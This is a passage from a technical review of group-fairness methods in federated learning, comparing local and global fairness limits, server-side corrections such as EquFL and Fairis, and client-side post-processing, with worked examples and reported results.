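|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
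| Probability of repaying | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

Every limit is zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The next table gives the best thresholds, with approval rates in brackets. The local gap is the same at both branches.

| Limits | Branch 1, A=0 | Branch 1, A=1 | Branch 2, A=0 | Branch 2, A=1 | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (20%) | 0.50 (60%) | 0.50 (40%) | 0.50 (80%) | −0.40 | −0.52 | 66.2% |
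| Local | 0.46 (28%) | 0.66 (28%) | 0.34 (72%) | 0.54 (72%) | 0 | −0.26 | 64.9% |
| Global | 0.37 (46%) | 0.63 (34%) | 0.37 (66%) | 0.63 (54%) | +0.12 | 0 | 62.8% |
| Both | 0.35 (50%) | 0.55 (50%) | 0.45 (50%) | 0.65 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |

The local limit lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. At each branch, the threshold for the smaller group moves four times as far as the threshold for the larger one, because closing the gap this way changes fewer decisions. Each branch ends up with an approval rate close to that of its larger group. Half of the global gap remains because the larger group is not the same at every branch.

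The global limit lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. It shifts a group's threshold by the same amount at both branches, with $\lambda = 0.13$. This closes the global gap but overcorrects locally, so both branches now favour group A=0.

Meeting both limits lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. The global multiplier rises to 0.183, and each branch adds a local multiplier of −0.027 to correct the overshoot. In a college-style conflict, the loss is only slightly larger than under the global limit alone. But a branch that already meets its local limit loses another 2.4 points when the global limit is added, and it can't find the right thresholds without the server's multiplier.

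### A local method and a global method as clients diverge

*LoGoFair* also compares FCFL, which targets local gaps, with FedFB, which targets the global one. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021) introduced FCFL in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* to make a shared model fair at every client, such as each hospital in a network. They worried that closing local gaps could make the model much less accurate at some clients than at others.

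FCFL sets a limit on each client's gap and trains one shared model in two stages. The first stage minimises the loss of the worst-off client while keeping every gap within its limit. To avoid needlessly harming the other clients, the second stage reduces the average loss without breaking the limits or raising any client's loss above its level at the end of the first stage.

The identity of the worst-off client can change from one step to the next, so the first stage uses a smooth approximation to the largest loss:

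$$\tau \ln \sum_k e^{L_k/\tau}$$

With losses of 0.4 and 0.6 and $\tau = 0.1$, this gives 0.613, slightly above the true maximum. FCFL uses the same approximation for the gaps. It aims for local fairness but isn't purely client-side, because it has to weigh the clients' losses and gaps against each other.

The comparison used five clients, a Dirichlet distribution to split the data by group, and demographic parity as the fairness criterion. ENEM contains results from Brazil's college entrance exam, with race as the sensitive attribute. The local gap is the largest gap at any single client.

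| Dataset | Alpha | FCFL: local gap | FCFL: global gap | FedFB: local gap | FedFB: global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100 | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| Adult | 5 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.066 |
| Adult | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.117 | 0.077 |
| ENEM | 100 | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| ENEM | 5 | 0.062 | 0.107 | 0.150 | 0.081 |
| ENEM | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
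| CelebA | 100 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| CelebA | 5 | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.072 |

When clients were similar, each method also reduced the gap it wasn't designed for. FCFL's global gap was about half of FedAvg's on all three datasets at alpha 100, but only 5% to 16% smaller at alpha 0.5. FedFB's global gap barely changed as alpha fell, but its local gap on ENEM doubled. This is what one would expect if local and global fairness are less closely linked when clients differ more.

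However, *FedFACT* reports almost the reverse for FCFL on Adult at the same alpha, with a global gap of 0.085 and a local gap of 0.146. Three researchers worked on both papers, and the two papers' figures for FedFB and FairFed on Adult agree closely. FCFL's columns may be swapped in one paper. LoGoFair's figures fit FCFL's design better, but the conflict weakens the evidence that a local method fails on global fairness.

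### FedFACT's costs for errors

The training version of FedFACT uses the same kind of Lagrange multipliers but builds them into the loss. This is cost-sensitive learning, where some errors count more than others. The weight of each error depends on the person's group, client and label, and changes with the multipliers.

In the bank example with only the global limit, approving someone from group A=1 carries a charge of 0.13/0.5 = 0.26. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, before the charge. FedFACT adds a constant to make every value positive. With a constant of 0.30, the values for group A=1 are:

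| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Would default | 0.04 | 1.30 |

Ordinary training rewards only the decision that matches the label, while FedFACT rewards both decisions in proportion to these values. If a fraction $\eta$ of similar people would repay, approval has an average value of $\eta + 0.04$ and rejection has an average value of $1.30 - \eta$. Approval is at least as valuable as rejection when $\eta \ge 0.63$, the same threshold as before.

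The training data must include each person's group, but the model doesn't need it to make a decision. For each set of features, the model learns from the average penalty across the people who have those features. If they are equally likely to come from either group, the added penalty for one group and the reduction for the other cancel out in this example, and the threshold stays at 0.5.

FedFACT also gives each client a personal model alongside the shared one. A round works as follows:

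1. The server sends out the shared model and $\lambda$.
2. Each client mixes the predictions of the two models, giving more weight to the one with the lower loss. It measures its local gap and its contribution to the global gap.
3. It trains both models with the current costs and adjusts its local price.
4. It sends back the change in the shared model and its contribution to the change in $\lambda$. The personal model and the local price stay with the client.
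5. The server averages the model changes by amount of data and updates $\lambda$.

FedFACT's post-training version resembles LoGoFair and exchanges only $\lambda$. It also handles more than two groups or labels. *FedFACT* does not compare the two methods experimentally, on the grounds that its theory covers LoGoFair's classifier for the same fairness measure.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments used two clients for COMPAS and five for the other datasets, and averaged five runs without reporting their spread. Each cell below gives accuracy, the global demographic parity gap and the largest local gap. FedFACT's limit was 0.01 for both the global and local gaps. In the first table, the data were split across clients by group, using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5.

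| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.7%, 0.277, 0.359 | 84.5%, 0.177, 0.231 | 89.1%, 0.144, 0.131 | 72.5%, 0.216, 0.219 |
| FairFed | 59.4%, 0.101, 0.102 | 80.7%, 0.098, 0.143 | 81.9%, 0.070, 0.106 | 64.9%, 0.098, 0.173 |
| FedFB | 58.1%, 0.088, 0.098 | 81.9%, 0.075, 0.117 | 85.3%, 0.119, 0.095 | 68.9%, 0.082, 0.165 |
| FCFL | 56.5%, 0.065, 0.061 | 81.9%, 0.085, 0.146 | 83.8%, 0.070, 0.109 | 66.2%, 0.075, 0.089 |
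| Duan and colleagues | 64.5%, 0.059, 0.094 | 81.1%, 0.026, 0.059 | 85.6%, 0.031, 0.058 | 69.0%, 0.047, 0.069 |
| FedFACT, during training | 61.2%, 0.041, 0.073 | 82.0%, 0.001, 0.040 | 86.2%, 0.038, 0.047 | 68.3%, 0.049, 0.049 |
| FedFACT, after training | 67.3%, 0.014, 0.064 | 82.7%, 0.013, 0.027 | 87.1%, 0.009, 0.017 | 71.2%, 0.006, 0.020 |

The second split varies how strongly group and label are associated. Some clients get more positively labeled people from group A=1 and negatively labeled people from group A=0, while others get more of the opposite combinations.

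| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.1%, 0.251, 0.404 | 85.3%, 0.160, 0.236 | 89.9%, 0.136, 0.174 | 72.4%, 0.182, 0.307 |
| FairFed | 61.9%, 0.183, 0.245 | 81.9%, 0.107, 0.128 | 82.5%, 0.067, 0.142 | 63.8%, 0.092, 0.241 |
| FedFB | 60.2%, 0.128, 0.133 | 81.1%, 0.095, 0.101 | 86.0%, 0.112, 0.128 | 68.8%, 0.067, 0.232 |
| FCFL | 60.0%, 0.150, 0.151 | 79.1%, 0.053, 0.060 | 84.5%, 0.066, 0.146 | 66.1%, 0.104, 0.125 |
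| Duan and colleagues | 63.0%, 0.077, 0.104 | 81.0%, 0.029, 0.057 | 86.3%, 0.050, 0.076 | 66.9%, 0.020, 0.072 |
| FedFACT, during training | 61.4%, 0.068, 0.079 | 81.2%, 0.006, 0.024 | 86.4%, 0.036, 0.063 | 65.6%, 0.004, 0.018 |
| FedFACT, after training | 64.4%, 0.041, 0.068 | 81.3%, 0.005, 0.029 | 87.8%, 0.009, 0.025 | 70.9%, 0.007, 0.021 |

The version of FedFACT applied after training is the most accurate of the fairness methods in nearly every case, and its gaps are usually the smallest or close to it. But it has an advantage over FairFed, FedFB and FCFL, which each produce one shared model, because it can treat clients differently and uses the sensitive attribute to make decisions. The method from Duan and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also adjusts decisions by group and client. FedFACT was still more accurate and had smaller gaps of both kinds in all eight tests, although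 its lead in accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 4.0 points.

The definition of the gap in *FedFACT*'s experiments is uncertain. The paper's appendix measures the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate. But the experiments probably used the difference between the two groups' rates, as *LoGoFair* does, because the two papers report almost the same global gap for FedAvg on Adult (0.177 in *FedFACT* and 0.176 in *LoGoFair*). *FedFACT* also names race as the sensitive attribute for CelebA in one place and gender in another.

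### Why the baselines look so weak

FairFed reaches only 59.4% accuracy on COMPAS in FedFACT's table, while Ezzeldin and colleagues originally reported about 67%. Data preparation doesn't seem to be the reason, since FedAvg does better in this table than in other papers. For example, FedAvg's accuracy on COMPAS was four points lower, at 65.7%, in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*.

A more likely reason is that FairFed had to remove much more bias. In its original tests on COMPAS, it narrowed an equal opportunity gap of 0.065 by less than 0.01 at alpha 0.1, while here it cut a demographic parity gap from 0.277 to 0.101. *FedFACT* also describes imposing strict fairness requirements in its main comparison, whereas Ezzeldin and colleagues chose settings for accuracy.

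The local debiasing may differ as well. FedFACT lists a parameter for FairFed's local debiasing, with values between 0.005 and 0.05. Local reweighting has no such parameter, but FairBatch does, and the values overlap with those for FedFB's step size. The clients therefore probably used FairBatch or something similar.

The number of clients could matter too. With only two, the model may end up training on one client's data alone if FairFed keeps reducing the other's weight.

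FedFB also looks worse here than in its own paper, with a gap on Adult of 0.075 instead of 0.028, partly because that paper measured the distance from the overall rate. Since the baselines are so sensitive to their settings, the table is better evidence that FedFACT works than of how much it outperforms them.

### How much the global limit adds

Both papers also tested their methods with only the local limits. In the versions that adjust a finished model, each client sets its thresholds from its own data, and the server has no role in fairness. The table gives the global gap for these versions, with LoGoFair's results at alpha 0.5.

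| Test | Dataset | FedAvg | Local limits only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGoFair | Adult | 0.176 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| LoGoFair | ENEM | 0.195 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| LoGoFair | CelebA | 0.144 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| FedFACT, Dirichlet split | COMPAS | 0.277 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| FedFACT, Dirichlet split | Adult | 0.177 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| FedFACT, Dirichlet split | CelebA | 0.144 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
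| FedFACT, Dirichlet split | ENEM | 0.216 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| FedFACT, second split | COMPAS | 0.251 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| FedFACT, second split | Adult | 0.160 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| FedFACT, second split | CelebA | 0.136 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| FedFACT, second split | ENEM | 0.182 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Limiting local bias alone removed between 64% and 97% of the global gap. Adding a limit on global bias reduced the gap by at most another 0.032, and in two tests didn't reduce it at all. In LoGoFair's tests, the global limit lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

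These results count against the idea that global fairness always needs help from the server. But the splits are much milder than in the bank example, where closing the local gaps left approval rates of 28% at one branch and 72% at the other. A Dirichlet split by group keeps label shares within each group similar across clients, so approval rates can't differ that much. The global limit helped most in LoGoFair's tests, where it cut the remaining gap by 43% to 68%. Whether that reduction justifies exchanging $\lambda$ depends on how strict the requirement is.

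### What the guarantees assume

FedFACT and LoGoFair both prove that, given exact probabilities and unlimited data, their thresholds meet every limit with the fewest possible errors. The proofs also assume that scores vary continuously, so that no large share of people has a score exactly equal to a threshold. Adding a little random noise to the scores ensures this.

For the training version, *FedFACT* proves that after $T$ rounds the solution is within

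$$\bar\rho + \frac{16B^2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the ideal balance between the model and the prices. Here $\bar\rho$ is how far the clients' models fall short of the best response to the prices, and $B$ is the largest total the prices may reach. The experiments used $B = 5$ and at most 80 rounds, so the second term is 400/8.9, or about 45. As error rates and gaps can't exceed 1, this says nothing useful about the actual runs. It would take 16 million rounds to bring the term down to 0.1.

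A second theorem limits how far the gaps can exceed their limits, but this bound is at least $1/B$, or 0.2, even with perfect training and unlimited data. That is larger than FedAvg's global gap on Adult. The analysis of the clients' training also requires a convex loss, which holds for the logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS but not for the deep network on CelebA. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the experiments, where training settled in under 40 rounds and the gaps were far below these bounds.

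Adjusting a finished model requires knowing the sensitive attribute for every decision. A lender may not know an applicant's race, and the law may forbid it from using different thresholds for women and men. FedFACT's training version avoids this requirement, but it was six points less accurate on COMPAS with the Dirichlet split than the version that uses the attribute.

The clients also need enough data on each group. In the Adult split at alpha 0.1 described earlier, one client had only 43 people from group A=0. LoGoFair sets aside 35% of the data for choosing thresholds, which would be about 15 of those people. An approval rate of 20% measured on 15 people has a standard error of 0.10, ten times the limit of 0.01 in the experiments. LoGoFair's tests went no lower than alpha 0.5, where such small groups are less likely.

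FedFACT's theorem for finished models requires an amount of data that grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's share at any client. At another client in that split, group A=0 made up 0.4% of the data, so for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, each client would need at least 120,000 data points, more than twice the size of the whole Adult dataset. Although this condition is sufficient rather than necessary, local gaps did miss their targets in practice. With both limits set to zero on Adult, LoGoFair had a global gap of 0.004 and a local gap of 0.044. The global gap is easier to control because it is calculated from all clients' data.

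In *FedFACT*'s tests on problems with four or five labels, the version applied during training was fairer than the version applied to finished models, because some groups were very small at individual clients. The paper therefore treats the two versions as complementary.

Finally, the server relies on clients to report honestly about $\lambda$. In the bank example with only a global limit, a dishonest client that kept $\lambda$ at 0.18 instead of 0.13 would move every threshold by 0.05 and create a global gap of 0.20 in favour of group A=0. Local limits would restrict the damage at each honest client, but they wouldn't correct $\lambda$. FedFACT caps the size of $\lambda$, while LoGoFair's server just adds up the changes. As with FairFed, secure aggregation would make such dishonesty hard to detect. Neither paper tests its method against dishonest clients.

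## EquFL, Fairis and local post-processing: intervening on one side only

In the tests of LoGoFair and FedFACT, limiting local bias alone removed most of the global gap, without any server-side intervention. Intervening on one side may therefore be enough. Three recent methods test this possibility. EquFL and Fairis change only what the server does, while Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, change only what the clients do.

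### How EquFL builds its correction

EquFL, the method in *When the Server Steps In*, leaves the clients' training as it is. The server adds a correction of its own to their averaged update. To work out the correction it needs data on which to measure unfairness, and the clients don't send any, so it makes up a dataset:

1. During the first half of training, the server runs ordinary FedAvg and saves the global model from each round.
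2. It creates 1,000 artificial records, each with features and a label.
3. It picks an earlier and a later saved model, trains the earlier one on the artificial records for a few steps, and measures how far the result is from the later one.
4. It adjusts the features and labels by gradient descent to reduce this distance, then repeats the process with other pairs of saved models.

If the artificial records change the model the same way the clients' data did, they probably contain similar patterns, including the relation between group and label. The census data includes sex as a feature, so every artificial record has a value for it. If a lender left race out of the model's inputs, the artificial records wouldn't include it either, and the server couldn't measure a racial gap.

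In the second half of training, the server calculates a fairness loss on these records in every round. For equalized odds, this is

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| \ell_{0,y} - \ell_{1,y} \right|$$

where $\ell_{a,y}$ is the model's mean loss for artificial people in group $a$ with label $y$. Losses stand in for error rates because they change smoothly with the model. The gradient of the fairness loss, $g_t$, is the correction. The server adds it to the clients' averaged update $u_t$:

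$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - r\,(u_t + \gamma\, g_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the global model, $r$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction.

The demographic parity version compares the groups' mean losses without separating the labels, which is closer to testing for equal accuracy. In the lender's example, perfect predictions would have almost no loss in either group but would approve 40% of one group and 60% of the other.

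With FedAvg, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so secure aggregation still works. EquFL also works with other ways of combining updates. When the server took the median of each parameter instead of the mean, its correction cut the equalized odds gap from 0.061 to 0.037.

Step 3 compares two models parameter by parameter, so both must have the same architecture. But the paper reports that the server's network differed from the clients', and it doesn't explain how the server's network could then start from a saved global model.

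### Why a correction can do more than weights

In the example of the two bank branches, the uploads were (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and every weighted average left a gap of at least 0.5 at one branch. A correction isn't a mixture of the uploads, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

Suppose the artificial records match the two branches' pooled data, and the server measures the gap between the groups' mean scores. In the pooled data, the groups differ by half a unit each in average income and average years at their address. The equal average, (0.5, 0.5, 1), therefore has a gap of 0.5, and the gradient of that gap is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting the gradient once gives (0, 0, 1), the fair and useful model that no choice of weights could reach. The clients' training in the next round may move the model back towards the unfair features, so the final model depends on the strength of the correction.

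The server corrects only the global gap. If the averaged model were (0.5, −0.5, 1), the branches would have gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, the global gap would be zero, and the server would change nothing. The paper gives no gaps for individual clients, so its results don't show whether EquFL helps with local fairness.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem is about accuracy. If $L^*$ is the lowest average loss that any model can reach, then after $T$ corrected rounds

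$$L(\theta_T) - L^* \le \frac{C}{T+s}$$

where $C$ and $s$ are constants. The theorem requires both the learning rate and $\gamma$ to shrink towards zero as training goes on. The paper concludes that EquFL doesn't sacrifice accuracy. But under the theorem's assumptions only one model has the lowest loss, and it is the same one that FedAvg would reach. As EquFL approaches that model, its fairness gap approaches FedAvg's too. The experiments kept $\gamma$ at 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

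The second theorem shows that, starting from the same global model, one round with the correction gives a lower fairness loss than one round without it. It doesn't compare two complete training runs, because the models would differ after the first corrected round. The theorem assumes that the gradient on the artificial records is close to the gradient on the clients' real data, and that the gradient on the artificial records is larger than the error between the two. The experiments don't measure this error.

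Both theorems assume that the fairness loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it has no corners and curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola. An absolute difference between two losses generally doesn't satisfy these assumptions. If the groups' losses are $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$, the absolute difference is $4|w|$, which has straight sides and a corner at zero. The case for EquFL therefore depends on its experiments.

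### What EquFL achieved

The main tests used census data with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients. The table gives the equalized odds gap between the sexes and then accuracy, both averaged over five runs. The paper doesn't report the spread across runs, which it describes as minimal. In the two rows with random corrections, the server added random numbers instead of a calculated correction.

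| Method | Income | Employment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.061, 74.9% | 0.026, 71.0% | 0.056, 82.4% |
| Local reweighting | 0.048, 73.9% | 0.024, 70.1% | 0.049, 81.1% |
| FairFed | 0.049, 75.3% | 0.025, 60.4% | 0.057, 82.0% |
| FedFB | 0.041, 74.2% | 0.022, 70.0% | 0.048, 80.2% |
| Random correction, uniform | 0.045, 72.2% | 0.027, 68.5% | 0.059, 80.5% |
| Random correction, normal | 0.066, 70.1% | 0.033, 70.3% | 0.079, 81.1% |
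| EquFL | 0.034, 70.8% | 0.021, 70.5% | 0.047, 81.7% |

EquFL had the smallest gap on every task, although its lead over FedFB on employment and health was only about 0.001. On income it cut the gap by 45% but lost about four points of accuracy, while FedFB cut it by a third and lost less than one point. When EquFL targeted demographic parity instead, the demographic parity gap fell by 71.5%, from 0.093 to 0.027, with a similar loss of accuracy.

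The random corrections are a useful control. On income, uniformly distributed corrections narrowed the gap more than FairFed or local reweighting did, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that a method works as intended. Normally distributed corrections lowered accuracy about as much as EquFL did but widened the gap, so EquFL's improvement can't come just from making the model worse.

The racial gap on income was far larger, and EquFL narrowed it only from 0.340 to 0.298. The paper's text gives reductions of 45.1% and 71.5% for race, but according to its table, those figures are for sex. The reductions for race were about 12% for equalized odds and 10% for demographic parity.

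The paper also compares EquFL with a purely client-side method, in which each client adds a fairness penalty to its loss. The penalty reduced the equalized odds gap between the sexes in income prediction by only 8%. A stronger penalty might have done better, but the paper reports neither the strength used nor the resulting accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that the server-side method is better. The paper also doesn't test EquFL together with client-side debiasing, so we don't know how much the clients could add.

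EquFL's results depend heavily on which models the server saves. The method cut the gap by 45% with models from the first 30 rounds, but by 6.5% with models from 30 randomly chosen rounds. Early models change more from round to round, which may make it easier to reconstruct the data behind the changes.

Correcting one measure can also affect the others. The correction for equalized odds reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.093 to 0.063, but it made the reliability of positive predictions less equal across groups. In the same comparison, a correction for this reliability appears to raise the demographic parity gap to 0.7122. That figure is probably a copying error, because the paper reports 0.7122 elsewhere as the model's accuracy.

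### Fairis

Fairis, from Trivedi and colleagues, changes only the weights in the average. Each client trains as usual, measures the absolute equal opportunity gap of its new model on its own data, and reports this score $F_k$ to the server. The client's weight is then

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant above 1, which keeps every weight positive. FairFed rewards clients whose gap is close to the global one, but Fairis rewards clients whose gap is close to zero. Trivedi and colleagues give an example with three clients, in which $\eta$ is 1.01. The last row adds the weights for $\eta = 1.32$, the other value in their experiments.

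| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1.01 minus the gap | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Weight | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| Weight if $\eta = 1.32$ | 17% | 41% | 42% |

Suppose all three gaps favour the same group, and the averaged model's gap is the average of the clients' gaps, as it is for mean scores with linear models. Equal weights would then give a gap of 0.42, and Fairis would give 0.26. No weights could bring the gap below 0.18, the smallest among the uploaded models.

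Fairis ignores how much data each client has, so Trivedi and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies each client's score term, $\eta - F_k$, by its number of data points. The table shows the average equal opportunity gap with five clients and three random seeds. Both versions use $\eta = 1.01$.

| Weights | German Credit | Taiwan Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.252 | 0.304 | 0.194 |
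| Fairis | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.184 |
| By size (FedAvg) | 0.098 | 0.161 | 0.209 |
| Fairis, adjusted for size | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.221 |
| FairFed's rule | 0.098 | 0.190 | 0.150 |

Fairis should be compared with equal weights, and its size-adjusted version with FedAvg. On Taiwan Credit, weighting by fairness narrowed the gap by about 0.07 in both comparisons. On German Credit it had no effect, because every client's score was close to zero. On Adult it narrowed the gap slightly in one comparison and widened it slightly in the other. The standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.25, so even the improvement on Taiwan Credit is uncertain.

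Trivedi and colleagues conclude that no rule is best on ordinary heterogeneous data. In another test on Taiwan Credit, ten clients shared only the first two layers of their models. The gap was 0.401 when the clients trained alone, 0.426 with FedAvg and 0.467 with Fairis, so the server's weights didn't offset the bias that came with collaboration.

Fairis is also meant to limit the influence of clients that deliberately send biased updates, as long as they report their scores honestly.

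The rule can do little when most clients are already unfair. The formula can also be written as

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar F - F_k}{K\eta - \sum_j F_j}$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\bar F$ is their average score. A client gains weight only by being fairer than average, however unfair the average is. With gaps of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, the weights would be 30%, 33% and 37%. If the gaps average out as before, the global gap would fall only from 0.550 to 0.546. In one of the experiments on Adult, a client that had trained to widen its gap got slightly more than a third of the weight, because the two ordinary clients had even larger gaps on average.

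Local scores can also miss the problem. In a case like the university departments, where every local gap is zero, Fairis would give all clients equal weight. Trivedi and colleagues accept that their rule can't create fairness that no client has and doesn't replace local debiasing.

EquFL and Fairis therefore differ in what the server can do alone. Fairis needs some clients to send fair updates, so it works best when clients also debias. EquFL doesn't need fair updates, but it needs artificial records that represent the clients' data well.

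### Adjusting the finished model at each client

Zhou and Goel leave fairness entirely to the clients. The clients and the server first train a model with plain FedAvg. Each client then adjusts its own copy using its own data and sends nothing back. LoGoFair's clients also adjust a finished model, but they rely on a number from the server to control the global gap.

One way to adjust the model is to override some of its decisions at random. The client chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision:

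$$p_{\hat y, a} = P(\text{approve} \mid \hat Y = \hat y, A = a)$$

It solves a linear program to find the probabilities that cause the fewest errors while giving both groups the same true positive and false positive rates.

Under the best solution, the lender in the earlier table turns down 22% of the people in group A=1 whom the model would approve, and approves 6% of the people in group A=0 whom the model would reject.

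| | True positive rate, A=0 | True positive rate, A=1 | False positive rate, A=0 | False positive rate, A=1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 79.0% |
| After | 62.5% | 62.5% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 73.4% |

The equalized odds gap falls from 0.20 to zero, mostly because group A=1 is treated worse. Two applicants with identical records may also get different decisions by chance, which would be hard to justify to the rejected applicant. And the lender has to know each applicant's group.

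The other way is to retrain only the last layer of the network, with a fairness penalty added to the loss. The earlier layers keep what the model learned from other clients' data. Unlike the first method, this one has settings to tune.

Both methods let clients pursue different fairness aims. One hospital could equalize error rates between women and men, while another could focus on age or do nothing. No information about groups leaves the client, and the second stage adds no communication.

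### Results at the clients

Zhou and Goel used a Dirichlet distribution to divide each of four datasets among four clients. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, a set of heart recordings with age over 60 as the sensitive attribute, and a set of chest X-rays with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives results at alpha 0.5, their most uneven split. Each cell shows the average local equalized odds gap, followed by accuracy. For the two medical datasets, accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing would score 50%.

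| Method | COMPAS | Adult | Heart recordings | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.418, 67.0% | 0.193, 84.7% | 0.342, 79.0% | 0.061, 84.6% |
| FairFed | 0.378, 67.4% | 0.158, 83.3% | 0.308, 78.0% | 0.031, 84.0% |
| FairFed with debiased features | 0.407, 65.2% | 0.199, 78.4% | – | – |
| Random overrides | 0.088, 61.0% | 0.060, 82.1% | 0.044, 68.4% | 0.039, 84.4% |
| Retrained last layer | – | – | 0.299, 80.3% | 0.037, 85.0% |

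On the first three datasets, random overrides reduced the average local gap by 69% to 87%. They did far better than FairFed with debiased features, which intervenes at both the clients and the server. As in the tests of FedFACT, FairFed is at a disadvantage because it gives every client the same model. It also aims to reduce the global gap rather than the local ones.

The overrides also made the model much less accurate on two of the datasets. Accuracy on the heart recordings fell by ten points, and by more than twelve when the clients were nearly identical. Retraining the last layer did much less harm to accuracy. It made the model slightly more accurate on the heart recordings, probably because it adapted the model to each client's patients, but it removed only an eighth of the gap.

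FairFed had the smallest average gap on the chest X-rays, where there was little bias to begin with. The average client's X-ray test set has only about 300 to 370 patients of each sex with the condition, so a difference in true positive rates at one client has a standard error of about 0.03. The methods' average gaps differ by less than that.

Averages can hide clients that benefit less. At one of the four Adult clients, the overrides reduced the gap only from 0.324 to 0.214. Zhou and Goel had also planned to test alpha 0.1 but dropped it because some clients had nobody with a particular combination of group and label. Those clients couldn't measure or close their gap, and a method that relies only on a client's own data can't solve this problem.

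### Local fairness only

All of these figures describe local fairness. Zhou and Goel average the local gaps, weighted by client size, but do not report the gap for the pooled data. As with the university departments, that gap could be large even if every local gap were zero.

In practice the overrides may well reduce the global gap too, as local limits did in the tests of LoGoFair and FedFACT on similar splits, but nobody in the framework checks whether they do. For a hospital that needs only local fairness, Zhou and Goel's results are good evidence that the server doesn't have to take part in the fairness step. A regulator would still need someone to add up the clients' counts to check the global gap.

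### Is client or server the right question?

Taik and colleagues object to dividing up fairness this way. They reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning, published up to December 2024, and identified five recurring pitfalls, two of which directly concern the division between clients and servers.

One pitfall is to treat federated learning as involving only a server and its clients. In a medical project, the client may be a hospital, but the model affects patients and doctors. In finance, regulators and auditors also have a stake. Taik and colleagues found that several papers don't specify whether they aim to protect institutions or individuals. A method can therefore be fair to every client even if nobody has considered who it might harm.

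The other pitfall is to intervene at one stage and ignore the rest. Most methods change how the server selects clients or combines their updates, or how the clients train. Few deal with how researchers define the task, choose the initial model or evaluate the result. For example, a model too large for older phones may exclude their owners before training starts, and later reweighting cannot supply the missing data.

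Biased labels raise the same problem. Taik and colleagues mention COMPAS as a dataset that can carry past injustice into a model. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour, a label based on new arrests is biased. EquFL, Fairis and the random overrides would all treat that label as correct, so they could report a small gap while the model repeats the bias.

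Taik and colleagues propose starting from possible harms instead. At each stage, from defining the task to deploying the model, developers would ask who could be harmed, by what kind of error or exclusion, and which definition of fairness fits that harm. The harms include worse service for some groups, unfair allocation of loans or treatment, stereotyping, loss of privacy, and damage to the reputation of clients that a security check wrongly flags as malicious. Developers would involve clients, domain experts and affected communities in these decisions, and test on data similar to the data the model will be used on.

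EquFL's experiments show why the choice of data matters. Besides the census tasks, *When the Server Steps In* reports results on pictures of digits and everyday objects, where the "sensitive attribute" is whether the class number is odd or even. A smaller gap between odd and even digits is weak evidence that EquFL would narrow gaps between groups of patients or borrowers.

There are good reasons for dividing interventions into client-side and server-side. The division reflects who holds which information, which constrains any remedy. Only a client can see which group each of its records belongs to, and no one can know the global gap without combining information across clients. The division is also compatible with asking whom the model might harm, which helps decide whether local or global fairness matters.

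The criticism that fairness methods are isolated fixes also applies less to group fairness than to the field as a whole. Taik and colleagues themselves note that many group fairness methods combine changes to local training with reweighting at the server, though these methods still cover only two neighbouring stages. In their review, Taik and colleagues found only one group fairness paper that intervened in how the server selects clients, and only one that both motivated and tested its method with real federated data.

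Taik and colleagues don't apply their alternative to a working system, so it isn't clear how much it would change the choice of method or the harm people experience.
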